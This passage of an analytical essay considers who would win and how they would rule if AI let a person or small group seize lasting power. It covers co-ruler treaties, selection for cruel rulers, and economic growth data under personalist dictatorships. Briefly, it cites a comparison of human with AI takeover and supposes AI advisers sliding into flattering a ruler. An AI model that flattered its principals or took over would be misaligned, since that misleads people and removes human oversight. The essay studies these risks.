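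Binding promises could also break up a group if only some of its members made them. In the trio with powers 3, 4 and 5, an enforceable treaty between the two weaker rulers would let them safely expel the strongest and go on sharing power as a pair. Each of the three would therefore want to be in the first pair to sign, unless they could all sign together.

The timing of binding treaties matters a great deal. Rulers who signed them while still roughly equal might share power for a very long time. If one ruler won before the technology for such treaties existed, he could later use it to make sure that nobody ever replaced him.

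### What kind of person wins

If the last ruler might stay for centuries, his character would matter more than any past dictator's. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have dark-triad traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Some would be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that took over might care about strange things, but Davidson thinks it would be less likely to want anyone to suffer. He leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

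To illustrate how strong this selection could be, suppose 1% of the people in a position to seize power are cruel, and that cruel people are ten times as likely as others to try. Then about 9% of those who try are cruel. Now suppose three of them take over together and later fight among themselves, and that a cruel ruler is three times as likely to win as each colleague who isn't cruel. The chance that the winner is cruel is then about 16%.

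A winner who had defeated his co-rulers might well be worse than an average plotter, because he would have won a second contest that rewards ruthlessness. The contest might also have changed him, since he would have killed or betrayed people he knew and might expect their friends to want revenge.

But someone who ruled alone from the start was never willing to share power, which is also a bad sign. If cruel people were 20 times as likely as others to attempt a takeover for themselves alone, about 17% of those who tried would be cruel, slightly more than in the example with two contests. The fight among co-rulers may also select for things other than cruelty. A decent ruler might strike first because he feared a colleague, and another might win only because his AI improved faster.

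Davidson also thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want in the long run. He has AI systems mostly in mind, but the same is true of people. This weakens the selection argument, because we can be fairly sure that a winner is willing to break rules, but much less sure that he enjoys hurting anyone.

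### Whether safety would make a ruler kinder

Davidson also gives a reason for hope. People often behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already had a secure position and enormous wealth would have less to gain from it. Optimists go further and argue that complete security would improve most people over time. Past rulers feared that losing power would mean death for themselves and their families, and they depended on their subjects' labour and on advisers who lied to them. In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production in a year, and his officials slaughtered breeding stock to meet the target, which wrecked production for years. An honest AI could have warned Khrushchev, and a ruler with automated factories could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.

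On this view, a ruler who began with slightly more goodwill than malice would have centuries to think, listen to critics and tire of being worshipped. Most people would rather be remembered as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

Pessimists expect that a ruler who did not need people would mistreat them. King Leopold II was a fairly ordinary constitutional monarch to the Belgians, while his agents in the Congo killed and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. The Congolese, unlike the Belgians, had no way to restrain him. An optimist can answer that Leopold wanted the rubber, and a ruler with robots would not need forced labour. This is a good answer to the worry about greed, but it does not help if the ruler wants everyone to follow his religion, or would rather fill the world with new beings that he likes better.

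The pessimists' best reply to the hope that AI would advise the ruler wisely is that rulers choose their advisers. A man who has just defeated all his rivals may not want an AI that tells him he is wrong. Optimists reply that he would have to ask for flattery deliberately and would know he had done so, whereas ordinary self-deception goes unnoticed. But he might repeatedly ask for a gentler tone and end up with flattery without ever deliberately asking for it. Comfort could also give him less reason to reconsider his life, since people often do so only when something has gone wrong.

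According to *How to make the future better*, most people are unlikely to arrive at the best moral views, so a dictator probably would not either. A sole ruler would also have no one to make moral trades with. If the ruler didn't care about animals, for instance, there would be no co-ruler who did and could offer something in exchange for treating them better.

It might even be hard to tell whether a ruler was treating people well, since happy subjects would be weak evidence if they had been designed to approve of the regime. Forethought points out that most of the population might be AI systems designed this way, so a dictatorship could last without any surveillance or force.

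History gives some support to both sides. Stalin had beaten his main rivals by 1930, but the mass arrests came in 1936–38, so winning did not make him kinder. Octavian helped draw up death lists of fellow Romans in 43 BC, but ruled much more mildly as Augustus once he had no serious rival. Stalin may never have felt safe, and Augustus still needed the cooperation of Rome's upper class, so neither case shows what a person would do with completely secure power. The optimists may be right about most people. But even a small chance that the ruler was a sadist would be very serious if he could not be replaced, and the struggle for power makes that chance larger.

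### Economic growth under one ruler

The evidence on how personal rule has affected incomes is better. Blattman and his co-authors separate personalist dictatorships from institutionalised ones, using data on up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. On one set of measures, incomes grew by 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised dictatorships and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes incomes 64% higher after 50 years.

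These averages might only show that poor or troubled countries tend to get personal rulers. The researchers therefore compared each country with itself over time, allowed for events that affected the whole world in a given year, and took account of income in the previous four years, since regimes often change during a slump. They repeated the analysis with six measures of personalism. Blattman and colleagues obtained these estimates of how much lower or higher income was in the first year of a personalist dictatorship, compared with an institutionalised one:

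| Measure of personalism | Difference in income | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's consolidation of power (two versions) | −1.0% and −1.1% | Yes |
| No branch of government with a veto | −0.9% | Yes |
| Expert classification of the regime as personalist | −0.6% | No |
| Personalism index | +0.1% | No |
| Weak constraints on the executive | +0.1% | No |
| Power concentrated in the presidency | +0.2% | No |

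Institutionalised dictatorships did about as well as democracies on every measure, so where dictatorships did worse, the gap came from the personalist ones. With other sources of income data, the expert classification usually showed a significant penalty for personalist rule, but Geddes, Wright and Frantz's personalism index showed none. The measures of personalism agree only weakly, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on how one defines personal rule.

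The study's definition of personalism also differs from one-person rule. It covers power held by an individual "or small elite", so three rulers with no party or legislature to restrain them might count as personalist. The measures broadly agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist, although Barros found that the other commanders could block him. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of strong institutions than for that of having three rulers instead of one.

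The penalty might not carry over to an economy run by AI, given its possible causes. Depending on the measure, personalist dictatorships had either less private investment, or fewer children in school and more child deaths. They also had more riots on one measure and more civil war on another. Investors hold back when a ruler can take their property, but a ruler who owned the robots and factories would not need investors. Education would add little to output if machines did the work, and AI police might stop riots before they did damage. Dictators may also choose loyal subordinates over competent ones, but an obedient AI could be both loyal and competent.

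A sole ruler's economy might grow as fast as any other, at least until he made a mistake that no colleague was there to stop. Growth would be a poor measure of how his subjects lived, because he could close every school and clinic and be just as rich.
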